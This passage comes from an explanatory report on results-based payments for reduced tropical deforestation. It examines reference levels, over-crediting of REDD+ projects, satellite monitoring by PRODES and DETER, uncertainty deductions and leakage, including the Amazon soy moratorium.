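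The oldest average, 19,632 square kilometres, is very hard to defend as a forecast for 2026. *Por que os desmatadores investem em destruir a floresta amazônica* (Soares et al., 2026) puts the recent peak at 13,000 square kilometres in 2021, when Bolsonaro was president and enforcement was weak. Using the oldest average assumes that without payments Brazil would have lost about 50% more forest than in that year. The 2024–2025 average is probably too low, since it covers only years in which Lula's government was already enforcing the law.

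The seller earns more if the reference period covers years of high deforestation. Brazil lost more than 45,000 square kilometres of forest in 2019–2022, or at least 11,250 a year, according to ETV Bharat's *Brazil Says Amazon Deforestation Fell To The Lowest Level Since 1988* (2026). Measured against that average, the 2026 result would be worth about $1.45 billion, nearly three times its value against 2024–2025. Brazil would in effect be paid more because it had stopped enforcing its own laws for four years.

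Politics also makes the forecast unreliable. Clearing rose by about 60% under Bolsonaro and then fell by 71% under Lula. Days before the presidential runoff of October 2026, polls had Lula level with Bolsonaro's son, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Deforestation in Brazil Amazon hits nearly four-decade low* (2026). A payer could not have predicted the winner from the average clearing of past years.

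### Who chooses the numbers

The country seeking payment proposes the reference period, the definition of forest and the carbon stock per hectare. Each of these choices can favour that country even if it is defensible.

Measured deforestation depends on which losses are counted. INPE maps clearings as small as one hectare, but its annual rate includes only those larger than 6.25 hectares, to stay comparable with its series since 1988. The rate covers clear-cutting of primary forest and the last stage of gradual degradation, when the canopy has gone completely. It excludes forest that fire or logging has thinned but not destroyed, although ETV Bharat reports that degradation affects about 40% of the Amazon and has recently outpaced clear-cutting. A country whose losses are shifting from clearing to degradation can therefore report an improvement that overstates the reduction in its forest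 emissions.

Brazil acted against its own interest when it assumed a deliberately low carbon stock of 100 tonnes per hectare. At 320 tonnes, the top of the published range, every value in the table would be 3.2 times as high.

The UN's technical assessors can check whether the data, the forest definition and the calculation are consistent and clear enough for outsiders to reconstruct. They can recommend changes but cannot impose a level of their own. If a country proposes an average over a long period that includes its worst years of deforestation, and calculates it correctly, the assessors have little basis for objecting. The payer has to judge whether that average is a believable forecast.

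In 2019, the Green Climate Fund agreed to pay Brazil for reductions in deforestation made earlier in the decade. Critics objected that Brazil had measured the reductions against years of high clearing. According to CONAREDD+'s figures, clearing averaged 5,620 square kilometres a year in 2011–2015, which is 11,025 below the 1996–2010 average of 16,645. Measured against the 2006–2010 average, the reduction is 5,043, less than half as much.

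Brazil can reasonably reply that the fall after 2004 was real, and that a country that acted early would lose its reward if payers counted only the most recent years. In *Entendendo a eficácia do financiamento climático*, Forstater, Nakhooda and Watson (2013) found that government action played a key part in the fall, alongside lower commodity prices and a strong currency. But they also point out that Brazil's policies did not depend on foreign money, and that reference levels need revision if emissions are falling without it. A payment agreed in 2019 could not have caused anything that happened before 2016. At most, it could persuade governments that good results will eventually earn money, but clearing in Brazil was rising again when the Fund agreed to pay.

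### Why generous levels attract sellers

A payer with unbiased forecasts will still tend to overpay if joining is voluntary, because those who accept an offer are disproportionately those for whom it is too generous. *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs* (van Benthem and Kerr, 2013) analyses this problem as adverse selection.

Suppose two districts would each emit 100 tonnes without a programme. Each could cut 10 tonnes at a cost of $3 a tonne, and the payer offers $5 a tonne. The payer cannot know what each district would have emitted without the programme, so it sets the level at 120 tonnes for one and 80 for the other, which averages to the correct 100.

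- The district with the level of 120 joins and cuts its emissions to 90. It receives credit for 30 tonnes, of which 10 are real, and collects $150.
- The district with the level of 80 would still be above its level after cutting to 90. It would spend $30 and earn nothing, so it stays out.

The payer has spent $150 on 10 real tonnes, or $15 each, and has lost 10 tonnes that the other district could have supplied cheaply.

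Now suppose the payer sets one level of 200 tonnes for the whole province, and the two errors cancel. If the province gets both districts to cut, it emits 180 tonnes, receives credit for 20 tonnes of real reductions and collects $100. This illustrates van Benthem and Kerr's main result, that giving a whole region or nation a single level makes the programme more efficient and reduces how much the payer spends without getting a real reduction.

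Van Benthem and Kerr compare this with other remedies. A plain subsidy generous enough for everyone to join would capture all the cheap reductions, but rich countries would also pay for many that would have happened anyway. Paying less than full value for each tonne is inefficient, according to *Bigger is Better*, an earlier version of the paper. In the example, an offer of $2.50 would halve the price of the spurious tonnes, but neither district would then spend $3 on a real one. Stricter levels reduce the free credits but keep more sellers out.

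Measuring deforestation over a larger area reduces only the errors that cancel out between districts. If a recession slows clearing in every district, or a government inflates the reference level for the whole country, adding districts together doesn't remove the error. Countries can also decline to join, so some selection remains in which countries take part.

### Testing the forecasts of single projects

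Single-site projects are at the bad end of van Benthem and Kerr's scale, and their developers had more freedom in setting baselines than governments do. Under Verra's older rules, a developer chose among several methods, then picked the reference area and period used to predict clearing in the project. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four of those methods, one of which had no defined requirement that the reference area face pressures similar to the project's. "The more ‘catastrophic’ the baseline deforestation is, the more credits projects can claim," the environmental scientist Thales West said in Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*.

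In 2020, West and his co-authors used synthetic controls to test such forecasts in the Brazilian Amazon. This method combines unprotected sites, weighted so that their clearing matches the project's before the project began. If 60% of one site and 40% of another reproduce the project's earlier clearing, the same mixture's later clearing is an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Swinfield and colleagues compared the results for 11 of the projects with the developers' certified claims. The developers had based their forecasts on the high rates of clearing in the region before 2004. Government policy then reduced clearing across the region, and the developers probably took credit for part of the fall.

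Three years later, a larger study by West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, examined 27 Verra projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. Several projects had more than one site, making 31 sites in all, and the researchers dropped five whose controls fitted badly. Of the remaining 26, six showed some evidence of less clearing than their controls. The six included half of the Peruvian sites but none of the African ones. Even in Peru, the average project reduced clearing by an estimated 686 hectares a year, while the developers had forecast an average reduction of 3,661.

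The researchers could calculate the effect on credits for 18 projects, whose developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. With the synthetic controls as reference levels, 5.5 million of those, or 6.2%, corresponded to real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions, nearly three times that number. The study appeared in *Science* that August, and Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reported that about 94% of the credits had no real reductions behind them.

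West and colleagues offer three explanations for why the forecasts were too high. Developers may have honestly extrapolated from alarming trends, they usually had to keep the same forecast for ten years, and some may have inflated it to sell more credits. The data cannot show which forecasts were honest but wrong and which were deliberately inflated.

### The rebuttal

*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) called for the *Science* paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Mitchard is affiliated with Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one co-author with an advisory group at Verra, so they had an interest in the outcome. But several of their objections are specific enough to check.

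They begin with the global map of forest loss that West's group used. Suppose the map detects a share *d* of real clearing and wrongly marks a share *f* of standing forest as cleared, at the same rates in the project and its control. Then:

measured difference = true difference × (*d* − *f*)

In wet tropical forest, *d* is 0.83 and *f* is 0.002, so the map misses about 17% of the clearing a project prevented. In drier parts of Africa, one study found a *d* of 0.19 and an *f* of 0.08, so the map would miss 89%. A project there that had stopped all clearing would appear to have stopped about a tenth of it.

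Some controls were also poor matches. For a rainforest project in Congo, three of the four control areas lay in savanna woodland and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The project existed to stop a logging concession from operating, and that concession covered the whole project but none of the controls. Twenty-four of 30 sites failed stricter tests of fit. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the method, the result changed sign for seven sites.

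Finally, they found two calculation errors. West's group had divided the real reductions by the 89 million credits that developers had forecast, but the projects had issued only 65 million. It had also mixed pre-project clearing into the baselines. Correcting both errors raises the real share from 6.1% to 9.8%.

The objections about matching are serious for individual projects, and the map may have missed most of any effect at the African sites. But the corrected figures still don't justify the credits as a whole. Allowing for the map's error in wet forest as well only raises the corrected 9.8% to about 12%.

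### Studies since the rebuttal

Later studies used other samples and methods, and most of them again found large overclaims. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19% met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*. A less detailed news summary, Asianet Newsable's *Study reveals most forest based carbon credits lack real climate impact*, reports that 35 million of 228 million credits, about 15%, were real.

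Swinfield and colleagues, including West, combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. Forest loss was lower than in the controls in 36 projects, but the difference was statistically significant in only 12. Together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided clearing as the evaluations supported (uncertainty range 5.4 to 26.5). The average ratio per project was lower, at 4.1, because some of the biggest sellers overclaimed most. A University of Cambridge summary attributes much of the excess to nine projects. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, since a developer with an inflated forecast has more credits to sell.

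The researchers also tested the complaint that public maps miss clearing that the developers' own maps catch. In 36 project areas, a European satellite product found more clearing than the developers' maps did, a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. This is evidence against the complaint, but the researchers could not repeat the check in the reference areas because the developers had not reported rates for them.

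The choice of reference areas explains part of the excess. At one Peruvian project, the average travel time was 25.5 hours, compared with 13.8 hours in the neighbouring reference area, and forest covered 95% of the project but 78% of the reference area. Loggers and farmers were therefore more likely to reach the reference area first. Across the 17 projects with maps of their reference areas, the median rate of clearing in those areas was 0.69% a year, compared with 0.41% in matched controls, but the difference was not statistically significant. Swinfield and colleagues attribute the rest of the excess to unrealistic modelling.

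Developers also replied that outsiders miss local threats, such as a land dispute or a new settlement. If projects go where such threats are worst, comparing them with ordinary controls will understate their success. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) examined how strong a hidden threat would have to be to explain the excess claims. They compared it with travel time to the nearest town, the strongest factor they could observe. The 23 projects they studied had together claimed 3.9 times the estimated avoided clearing, although five had claimed too little. A hidden factor as strong as travel time would bring only five more projects into line with their claims. A factor three times as strong would still leave six projects overclaiming, and nobody has identified one of that size.

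The Climate Policy Initiative's model produces a much more favourable estimate, with 77% of the carbon on properties with projects in the Brazilian Amazon counted as additional. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because it is the share of standing carbon that owners would eventually have cleared, not the share of credits that developers were right to issue. It is also based on predicted choices, whereas the matching studies used observed outcomes in similar forest. The matching studies are therefore better evidence on whether past credits were real.

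Verra has since changed its rules so that it or the local jurisdiction, rather than the developer, calculates the level from historical averages in official data. The old methods are largely gone, but the University of Cambridge says the new ones are not yet fully in use. Swinfield and colleagues consider the change necessary but insufficient, and want certifiers to compare each project with matched forest after the fact. West and colleagues also favour such comparisons, but warn that somebody could degrade the control forest to make a project look better, and that controls may not last for the whole of a long project.

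Matching is also hardest to use for national programmes, where adverse selection is mildest. Evaluators can compare a reserve in Peru with thousands of similar patches of forest around it, but no country without an Amazon Fund is similar enough to Brazil to serve as a comparison. National programmes will therefore probably keep using averages of past deforestation, and payer and seller will have to bargain over which years to include.

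## Monitoring forests by satellite

The payment formula also needs a figure for how much forest people actually cleared. The payer and the seller have less to argue about here than with the reference level, because both can look at the same satellite images. But converting those images into an estimate of emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide takes several steps, and each can introduce an error.

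### From image to tonne

Brazil's annual survey, PRODES, has run since 1988 and measures clearing from each August to the following July. INPE's analysts long relied on images from American Landsat satellites, with pixels 30 metres wide. According to INPE's *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal* (2025), they now use European images with 10-metre pixels, plus radar, which works through cloud. Between 2000 and 2023, cloud left the survey with no usable view of 277,256 square kilometres in an average year, an area larger than the United Kingdom, and INPE had to estimate the clearing there.

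*Forest Guardians* (Pivetta, 2024) describes how about 25 technicians compare images from the start and end of the year and outline each new clearing on a screen. They identify clearings by colour, shape, texture and context, and a senior auditor then reviews the whole map. INPE has tried to automate more of this work, but *Promising Advances of Amazonian Monitoring Systems Throughout Vanguard Technology and Scientific Knowledge* (Soler, Silva and colleagues, 2021) reports that the semi-automatic methods made so many mistakes that correcting them by eye cancelled out the gain. Even with manual work, PRODES and its sister system together cost less than four cents per square kilometre.

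Gilberto Câmara, a former head of INPE, told Pivetta that the annual rate still includes most deforestation despite its 6.25-hectare minimum, because clearing small patches is too expensive to be worthwhile. The better argument for keeping the minimum is probably that it makes the rates comparable from year to year. If INPE began counting smaller patches now, measured deforestation would rise even if actual deforestation did not, and Brazil would lose payments unless it also recalculated its reference level.

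Better images can also change the recorded date of a clearing. INPE (2025) remapped the forest as it stood at the end of 2020, using 10-metre pixels and a minimum patch of half a hectare, and found that some clearings PRODES had dated to 2021–2024 already existed by then. If 2020 belongs to the reference period and 2021 to the payment period, redating a clearing from 2021 to 2020 benefits the seller by both raising the reference level and lowering measured deforestation in the payment period.

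The next step is to test the map against a random sample of points, which analysts classify separately using a longer series of images. Suppose a map of 1 million hectares shows 10,000 cleared and 990,000 standing. The analysts find that 95% of the points in the mapped clearings really are cleared, but so are 0.5% of the points in the mapped forest. The corrected area is:

(10,000 × 0.95) + (990,000 × 0.005) = 14,450 hectares

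This map classifies 99.5% of the land correctly, but the area actually cleared is 45% larger than the map shows. Standing forest covers so much more land than clearings do that even a tiny error rate in the area mapped as forest adds up to a large area of missed clearing.

INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 98.8%, give or take 0.4 percentage points, for the 2022 PRODES survey. A laboratory at the Federal University of Goiás checked 1,495 points across the 108 image scenes that INPE treats as priorities. The note replies to critics who say that PRODES makes many errors, and the result is evidence against them. But it doesn't give separate rates for missed clearings and false ones, which a payer would need to correct the measured area of clearing.

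Multiplying the corrected area by carbon per hectare gives the emissions. For 14,450 hectares, the Amazon Fund's original figure of 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare gives 5.3 million tonnes. The low and high ends of the published range for the Amazon's carbon stock would give 6.9 million and 17 million tonnes.

### Deducting for uncertainty

Some payers deduct a share of the result to allow for these errors. ART TREES, a standard for certifying forest credits from countries and large regions, has the seller run at least 10,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs and find the interval that holds 90% of the results. *Monte Carlo Simulation Tools for REDD+ Uncertainty Estimates* gives the formula for the deduction:

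share deducted = 0.524417 × (half-width of the interval, in %) ÷ 1.645006

If the errors follow a normal distribution, dividing the half-width by 1.645 gives the standard error. The buyer then has a 30% chance of paying for too many tonnes, even after the deduction.

Take a country with a reference level of 100 million tonnes and measured emissions of 80 million, and suppose that each figure is uncertain by 10% either way. The half-widths are therefore 10 million and 8 million tonnes. The two errors partly cancel, since the same agency produced both figures with similar methods. With a correlation of 0.5:

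- half-width of the reduction = √(10² + 8² − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 8) = 9.17 million tonnes
- as a share of the 20 million tonnes claimed = 45.8%
- share deducted = 0.524417 × 45.8% ÷ 1.645006 = 14.6%

The country loses 2.9 million tonnes and, at $5 a tonne, receives about $85 million instead of $100 million.

An error of 10% in each total has become an error of 46% in the difference between them, so the deduction depends heavily on which percentage goes into the formula. Yanai (2020) found that ART TREES based its deduction on the uncertainty of the two totals, whereas the Green Climate Fund and the World Bank's forest carbon fund used the uncertainty of the reduction. Putting 10% into the formula above would cost the country only $3.2 million. According to *REDD+ Uncertainty Training*, a tutorial on the rules, ART TREES also lets sellers leave out the error in the equations that convert a tree's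 measurements into its mass, so the deduction omits part of the uncertainty about carbon stock.

### The annual survey and the daily alerts

INPE launched a second system, DETER, in 2004 to tell the environmental police where clearing was under way. It gives up detail for speed.

| | PRODES | DETER |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a pixel | 10 m (30 m with Landsat) | 56–64 m |
| Frequency | One map a year | New images every one or two days |
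| Smallest patch | 1 ha mapped, 6.25 ha counted | 3 ha |
| Damaged but standing forest | Not counted | Mapped separately |
| Accuracy | 98.8% overall (2022) | No routine test as of 2021 |

Diniz, Souza and colleagues (*DETER-B*, 2015) tested the method DETER now uses and found that its estimates of cleared area per municipality were statistically equal to those of PRODES. But they compared only places that both systems had observed free of cloud. In normal use, DETER records less clearing from November to April, when cloud is thickest, and INPE's own researchers warn that it is unsuitable for measuring area precisely (Almeida, Perez and colleagues, *Monitoramento oficial da vegetação nativa brasileira por imagens de satélite*, 2025).

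The results of the last two years support the warning. DETER's alerts covered 4,495 square kilometres in 2024–25 and 2,874 in 2025–26 (Brandão 2026, *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano*). These areas were 78% of INPE's PRODES estimate in the first year and 86% in the second. Using the first year's ratio to predict the second year's PRODES figure would have given an estimate 11% too high.

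PRODES figures also change after publication. INPE issues an estimate each October from roughly half of its image tiles and a final figure the following year. The final figure for 2024 was 6,518 square kilometres, up from an estimate of 6,288. At the Amazon Fund's original rates, the extra 230 square kilometres would reduce the value of Brazil's result by $42 million. The record low of 3,335 square kilometres for 2026 is still an estimate.

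### What satellite images show poorly

In satellite images, a cattle pasture is easy to tell from a forest, but a thinned forest looks much like an intact one. Loggers typically take three to five trees per hectare, according to the Brazilian research institute Imazon (2013), and new leaves soon close the gaps. DETER's analysts therefore outline the whole area around the logging roads and loading yards, including untouched trees. Diniz and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to overestimate the logged area. The outlines also don't show how much carbon the loggers removed.

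Fire affects much larger areas. Diniz and colleagues mapped 7,111 square kilometres of burnt forest in July 2013 alone, more than the 5,757 square kilometres of clear-cutting and mining they found between late March and early September. Some burnt forest recovers and some dies over several years, so the area of a burn scar is a poor measure of emissions.

PRODES is designed to leave out regrowth. Once INPE has mapped a clearing, it masks that land in later surveys to avoid counting it twice. If forest grows back and somebody clears it again, PRODES records neither change. Censipam, the Brazilian defence ministry's Amazon monitoring centre, counted 5,480 square kilometres of clear-cutting in primary forest in 2025 and another 1,257 in regrown forest, so leaving out regrowth missed almost a fifth of the clearing.

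Plantations cause the opposite problem, because any system that detects only tall trees can count a stand of eucalyptus as forest. Carbon stock is harder still to measure, because optical images show the canopy but not the weight of the wood beneath it. Estimates therefore depend on measuring trees in sample plots and applying the results to forest that nobody has visited.

### Why two maps of one country disagree

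The University of Maryland produces the best-known global data on forest loss, which Global Forest Watch publishes. The university's software classifies each Landsat pixel, an area of 0.09 hectares, and records a loss when tree canopy above five metres disappears. It does not distinguish felling from fire or storm damage.

In Brazil, this definition includes several kinds of loss that PRODES leaves out. It counts patches between 0.09 and 6.25 hectares, and regrown forest once it is tall enough. On Censipam's figures, adding regrowth to primary forest raises the 2025 total by 23%. Burnt canopy can count too, so the Maryland figure can rise in a dry year while PRODES falls. Unlike PRODES, Maryland reports by calendar year. Users also often quote Maryland's figures for the Amazon biome, which is about 800,000 square kilometres smaller than the legal region PRODES covers.

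PRODES measures the conversion of old forest, and the Maryland data measures the loss of tree cover, so the two can differ even when both are right. Payers have to choose a measure that fits what they want to buy. Verra, for example, made its own maps for single-site projects because PRODES omits small clearings and "may underestimate total deforestation".

Measuring the reference level and the result with different systems is much riskier than using one imperfect system for both. An Imazon researcher told Pivetta that Imazon's monthly system normally detects 70% to 80% as much clearing as PRODES. Suppose Brazil took a reference level of 10,000 square kilometres from PRODES and then reported its result from a system that detects 75% as much. It would show a reduction of 2,500 square kilometres, worth $459 million at the Amazon Fund's original rates, even if clearing had not fallen.

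### Who checks the figures

An agency of the government seeking payment usually makes the first check. In Brazil this is INPE, although it has outside laboratories test its maps. For the Amazon Fund, a technical committee then certifies the conversion into tonnes, but a government can abolish such a committee, as Brazil's did in 2019. Carbon standards require an accredited auditor, who can examine the carbon plots and calculations as well as the map. But the seller usually hires the auditor, who then has a reason to stay on good terms with the seller.

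Outsiders can check cleared area without anyone's permission, because Landsat and Sentinel images are free. Imazon (2026) counted 309 square kilometres of new clearing in the Brazilian Amazon in June 2026. MapBiomas, a network of universities, NGOs and companies, checks alerts from several systems against commercial images with pixels under four metres wide. These sources are not fully independent. They share satellites, so cloud hides the same places from all of them, and MapBiomas adds clearings mapped by PRODES to its list to avoid omissions. Outsiders can't check carbon stock from free images.

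Landowners and other citizens can challenge individual clearings on INPE's map. By 2024 they had contested 683 of the 6.5 million clearings mapped across Brazil, and INPE had removed about 17 of the 683 (2.48%). This is weak evidence of the map's quality, though INPE cites it as such, because people have little reason to report a clearing that INPE missed on their land.

This arrangement faced its most serious test in 2019, when President Bolsonaro and his ministers attacked INPE's deforestation figures. INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão, defended the figures in public, and the government dismissed him in early August. A week later INPE reported that about 2,254 square kilometres of forest had been cleared in July, 278% more than a year earlier. The environment minister, Ricardo Salles, complained that the institute released its data in ways that suited "sensationalist interpretations" and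 attracted foreign donations, according to The Local's *Germany to suspend Amazon aid to Brazil*.

A single month of alerts is weak evidence of a rise in deforestation, since a clear month can reveal clearing that cloud had hidden earlier. But the annual PRODES figures confirmed the rise. They exceeded 10,000 square kilometres in 2019 for the first time since 2008 and stayed above that level through 2022. The government threatened to hire a private company to replace INPE but never did. A lower official figure would have had little credibility anyway, because Imazon and others were measuring the same forest from public images. Germany had already cited the reported increase when it moved to suspend €35 million in conservation aid.

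The data was far less useful for protecting the forest or the people who produced the data. Galvão lost his job, and Soler and colleagues reported in 2021 that INPE's budget had fallen significantly since 2019. Accurate maps also could not keep the Amazon Fund running once the committee that certified its emissions reductions no longer existed.

### Why clearing is easy to monitor

A government cannot keep foreign satellites from photographing its forests, and a 100-hectare clearing for cattle is too large to hide under a roof. A payer can therefore detect forest loss without the seller's cooperation, though it needs that cooperation to measure carbon on the ground.

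Clearing land for a ranch also takes weeks or months and happens in a fixed place, while satellites provide a new image every few days. One image a year is enough to measure the total area cleared that year, but police need alerts much sooner to catch the people responsible.

Finally, evidence of clearing lasts, because old-growth forest takes decades or longer to return and archived images show where it stood. An evaluator who doubts a government's figure can remeasure the same clearing years later, as INPE did when it corrected its own dates for clearings up to five years old.

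## Deforestation that moves elsewhere

Satellites record new clearing wherever it happens, but they don't show whether a payment somewhere else caused it. A payer therefore has to estimate how much extra forest people cleared outside the programme because of the restraint inside it. Murray (2008), in *Leakage from an Avoided Deforestation Compensation Policy*, expresses leakage as a ratio:

leakage = extra emissions elsewhere ÷ emissions the policy directly reduced

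If a programme saves 1 million tonnes at home and causes 200,000 tonnes abroad, leakage is 20%.

### Relocation and prices

Clearing can move because people and capital move, as when a logging company sends its crews to another concession.

Deforestation can also move through prices, without anyone relocating. If the protected forest would have become soy fields, less soy reaches the market and the price rises. Farmers on another continent then find more land worth clearing.

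The size of the price effect depends on why people were clearing forest. Murray expects little leakage abroad where families clear land to feed themselves or supply a local market, unless the restriction makes the country import more food. He expects much more where people clear land to produce goods that are traded worldwide. Farmers may also replace the lost crops without clearing forest elsewhere, by ploughing grassland or using more fertiliser, but this too releases greenhouse gases.

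### A formula for the price effect

Suppose a programme removes a quantity W of a crop from the market, while producers outside it supply Q. The price rises by a fraction r. Let S be the supply elasticity, the percentage by which outside producers raise output when the price rises by 1%. Let D be the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases (written here as a positive number). Then:

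- outside producers add S × r × Q
- buyers cut back by D × r × (Q + W)

Together these must equal the missing quantity W. Dividing the producers' addition by W removes r and gives the share of the missing crop that others replace:

share replaced = S ÷ [S + D × (1 + W/Q)]

Murray's formula for the leakage rate converts displaced crop production into displaced emissions. It multiplies the share of lost production that is replaced elsewhere by the emissions per tonne of crop outside the programme, divided by the emissions per tonne inside it.

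Take a programme that removes 1 million tonnes of soy from a market in which others supply 10 million, with both elasticities equal to 1. The price rises by 4.8%. Outside farmers grow 476,000 tonnes more and buyers do without the other 524,000. If the land is equally rich in carbon in both places, leakage is 48%, so a programme that saved 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at home would cut global emissions by only 5.2 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

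| Assumption changed | Leakage |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Buyers respond less to price (D = 0.3) | 75% |
| Outside land releases a third as much carbon per tonne of soy | 16% |
| Programme removes as much soy as all others supply | 33% |

Murray argues that a small programme can cause leakage even though it hardly moves the price, because the price hardly moves when other producers fill the gap. With both elasticities at 1, a tiny programme leaks 50%, more than any larger one would.

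The formula covers one commodity at a time. If builders replace tropical hardwood with steel or cement, the formula does not count the extra emissions from factories.

### Estimates from timber and farming

The best early evidence comes from the American Pacific Northwest, where the government restricted logging on federal land from the late 1980s. Wear and Murray (2004) used market data from the period to estimate how much of the lost harvest was replaced by logging elsewhere. Private land in the same region replaced 43%, other American regions 15% and Canada 26%, for a total of 84%. A study confined to the region would have missed almost half of this displacement.

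Gan and McCarl (2007) simulated world trade in forest products and found that other countries would replace 45% to 92% of a country's reduction in supply. Only Canada's leakage rate was below 50%. Regional groups of countries had less leakage than single countries, but the difference was smaller than one might expect. In the formula, too, even a programme that removes half the market's supply leaks a third of its reduction.

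Both studies measured leakage in timber. Leakage in carbon can be lower if loggers move to forests that hold less carbon. The few early estimates of carbon leakage vary widely. Simulations of American regions acting alone produced estimates from nearly zero to 92%. Sohngen and Brown (2004) estimated that a logging ban in a Bolivian national park would cause leakage of 2% to 38% within Bolivia.

Studies have also found displacement across borders. *Conservation Contracts and Political Regimes* (Harstad and Mideksa, 2017) cites an estimate of 23% leakage from Vietnam's forest conservation between 1987 and 2006, mostly through extra logging in Cambodia and Laos. Another study of six developing countries with recovering forests found that five had moved clearing abroad through their imports, according to Mongabay's *Good stewards of forests at home outsource deforestation abroad* (2010). Not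 all of that clearing is leakage from forest policy, because growing economies import more timber and food anyway.

A 2012 review that Harstad and Mideksa cite found leakage estimates from 5% to 95%, typically around 40%. More recent work has not narrowed this range to one rate. According to ACR, a carbon registry, Daigneault and colleagues (2025) found that leakage depends on a project's attributes. ACR also says the study's rates fit the deductions it already makes, but it has an interest in that conclusion. The typical rate of 40% therefore gives payers reason to worry about leakage, but it is a poor estimate for any particular country.

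### The soy moratorium and the Cerrado

The largest experiment in restraining one crop in one region took place in Brazil. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, soy traders agreed to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. The cut-off date for clearing later became July 2008, and the traders who joined bought about 90% of the region's soy. Nearly a third of new soy fields directly replaced forest before the agreement, but almost none did afterwards (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026, *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*).

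The Amazon's soy area still more than tripled, because farmers could expand onto 10 to 15 million hectares that others had already cleared. The moratorium restrained clearing without cutting soy output, which should have kept its effect on prices small. Soy expansion onto old pasture could still have pushed ranchers into the forest, but Rausch and colleagues report that in its first ten years the moratorium reduced clearing by 35%, or 1.8 million hectares, across areas at risk from soy, including land outside soy farms.

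The agreement did not cover the Cerrado, the savanna to the south and east, where traders could go on buying soy from new clearings. Rausch and colleagues accept that some pressure may have moved there, but they don't put a figure on it. They still call the moratorium the most effective voluntary policy of its kind. (WWF-Switzerland funded the research, and WWF-Brazil backed the moratorium in court.)

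The agreement has since collapsed. Aprosoja, the main soy farmers' lobby, objected that it punished farmers for legal clearing, since Brazilian law lets them clear up to 20% of their land in the Amazon. In August 2025 the competition authority, CADE, ordered a halt to the agreement, but a federal court suspended the order, according to Mongabay's *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now* (2025). Mato Grosso, a leading soy state, did more damage by withdrawing tax incentives from companies whose environmental rules are stricter than the law. On 5 January 2026 the traders' association, ABIOVE, announced it was leaving, Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) reports. Most traders ended their commitments early that year.

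In August the Supreme Court declared the moratorium constitutional and ordered an end to the cases against it, and CADE closed its cartel investigation. But the court also upheld the state laws that penalise companies for taking part (The Brazilian Report, *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left*). A trader can now legally rejoin, but would risk losing the tax incentive again. Before the ruling, Rausch and colleagues forecast that ending the moratorium would add 1.4 million hectares of clearing over ten years, give or take 0.67 million.

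That increase is not visible yet. Meia Hora reports that the Amazon's record low for the year to July 2026 coincided with one in the Cerrado, where people cleared 5,517 square kilometres, the least since measurements began in 2001. Over four years, clearing in the Cerrado fell by 48.4%, a smaller drop than in the Amazon. The Cerrado's total therefore didn't rise as the Amazon's fell, but leakage is still possible, because the relevant comparison is with what would have happened in the Cerrado if nobody had protected the Amazon. For example, both regions could have有 record lows even if protection pushed 1,000 square kilometres of clearing into the Cerrado, where the total would otherwise have been 4,517. Better enforcement or lower crop prices could have reduced clearing in both regions and hidden the transfer. The figures also don't cover Bolivia, and they include only about seven months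 after ABIOVE's announcement.

### Rules for buyers

A moratorium reduces demand for soy from new clearings by making it harder to sell. Governments can do the same by law. The European Union's deforestation regulation has a cut-off date of 2020, though Rausch and colleagues describe it as "weakened and delayed".

Such rules fail if only some buyers apply them. A trader can send soy from old fields to Europe and soy from new clearings to buyers without such rules, while farmers clear as much forest as before. More than 80% of the soy from the Amazon region goes abroad, with China taking 30%, according to Global Canopy's *Amazon Soy Moratorium*. European rules alone therefore leave a large market for soy from new clearings. The moratorium largely closed that market to such soy because nearly all the big traders followed the same rule, and because it covered whole properties, so a farmer could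 not sell them the crop from one field and send the rest elsewhere.

### Wider counting and fixed deductions

A national count includes clearing that moves within the country but misses clearing that moves across the border. ART TREES also accepts regions with at least 2.5 million hectares of forest, according to Emergent's *Eligibility criteria for forest governments* (2023). Because clearing can move from such a region to the rest of the country, the standard deducts a set percentage of the region's result. The deduction is smaller for regions that hold more of the national forest. Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, agreed with that principle but judged the proposed deductions too small compared with published estimates, especially for leakage through markets.

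Schneider and colleagues also objected that the draft deducted nothing for leakage abroad, the emissions that move to other countries when one country protects its forests. Suppose a country reports a reduction of 20 million tonnes and leakage abroad is 23%, the estimate for Vietnam. At $5 a tonne, the payer spends $23 million on 4.6 million tonnes that have moved to other countries. They concede that nobody can measure this leakage exactly, and propose a cautious deduction within the plausible range. That would correct the average payment, but a flat rate gives a government no reason to choose policies that cause less leakage, such as directing farmers to land that is already clear.

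Leakage disappears only if every country where clearing could move takes part. Countries that have cleared little gain almost nothing from a historical reference level, so they may stay out and attract the clearing. Murray considers giving every country the tropical average as its reference level, which would draw these countries in but would also pay them for doing nothing. Heavy clearers might leave, because they would have to cut their clearing much further before earning anything. A payer can therefore reduce leakage by accepting more payments that are not additional. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Justification for High Forest, Low Deforestation (HFLD) Crediting* cites the risk of leakage as a reason to credit countries that have cleared little.

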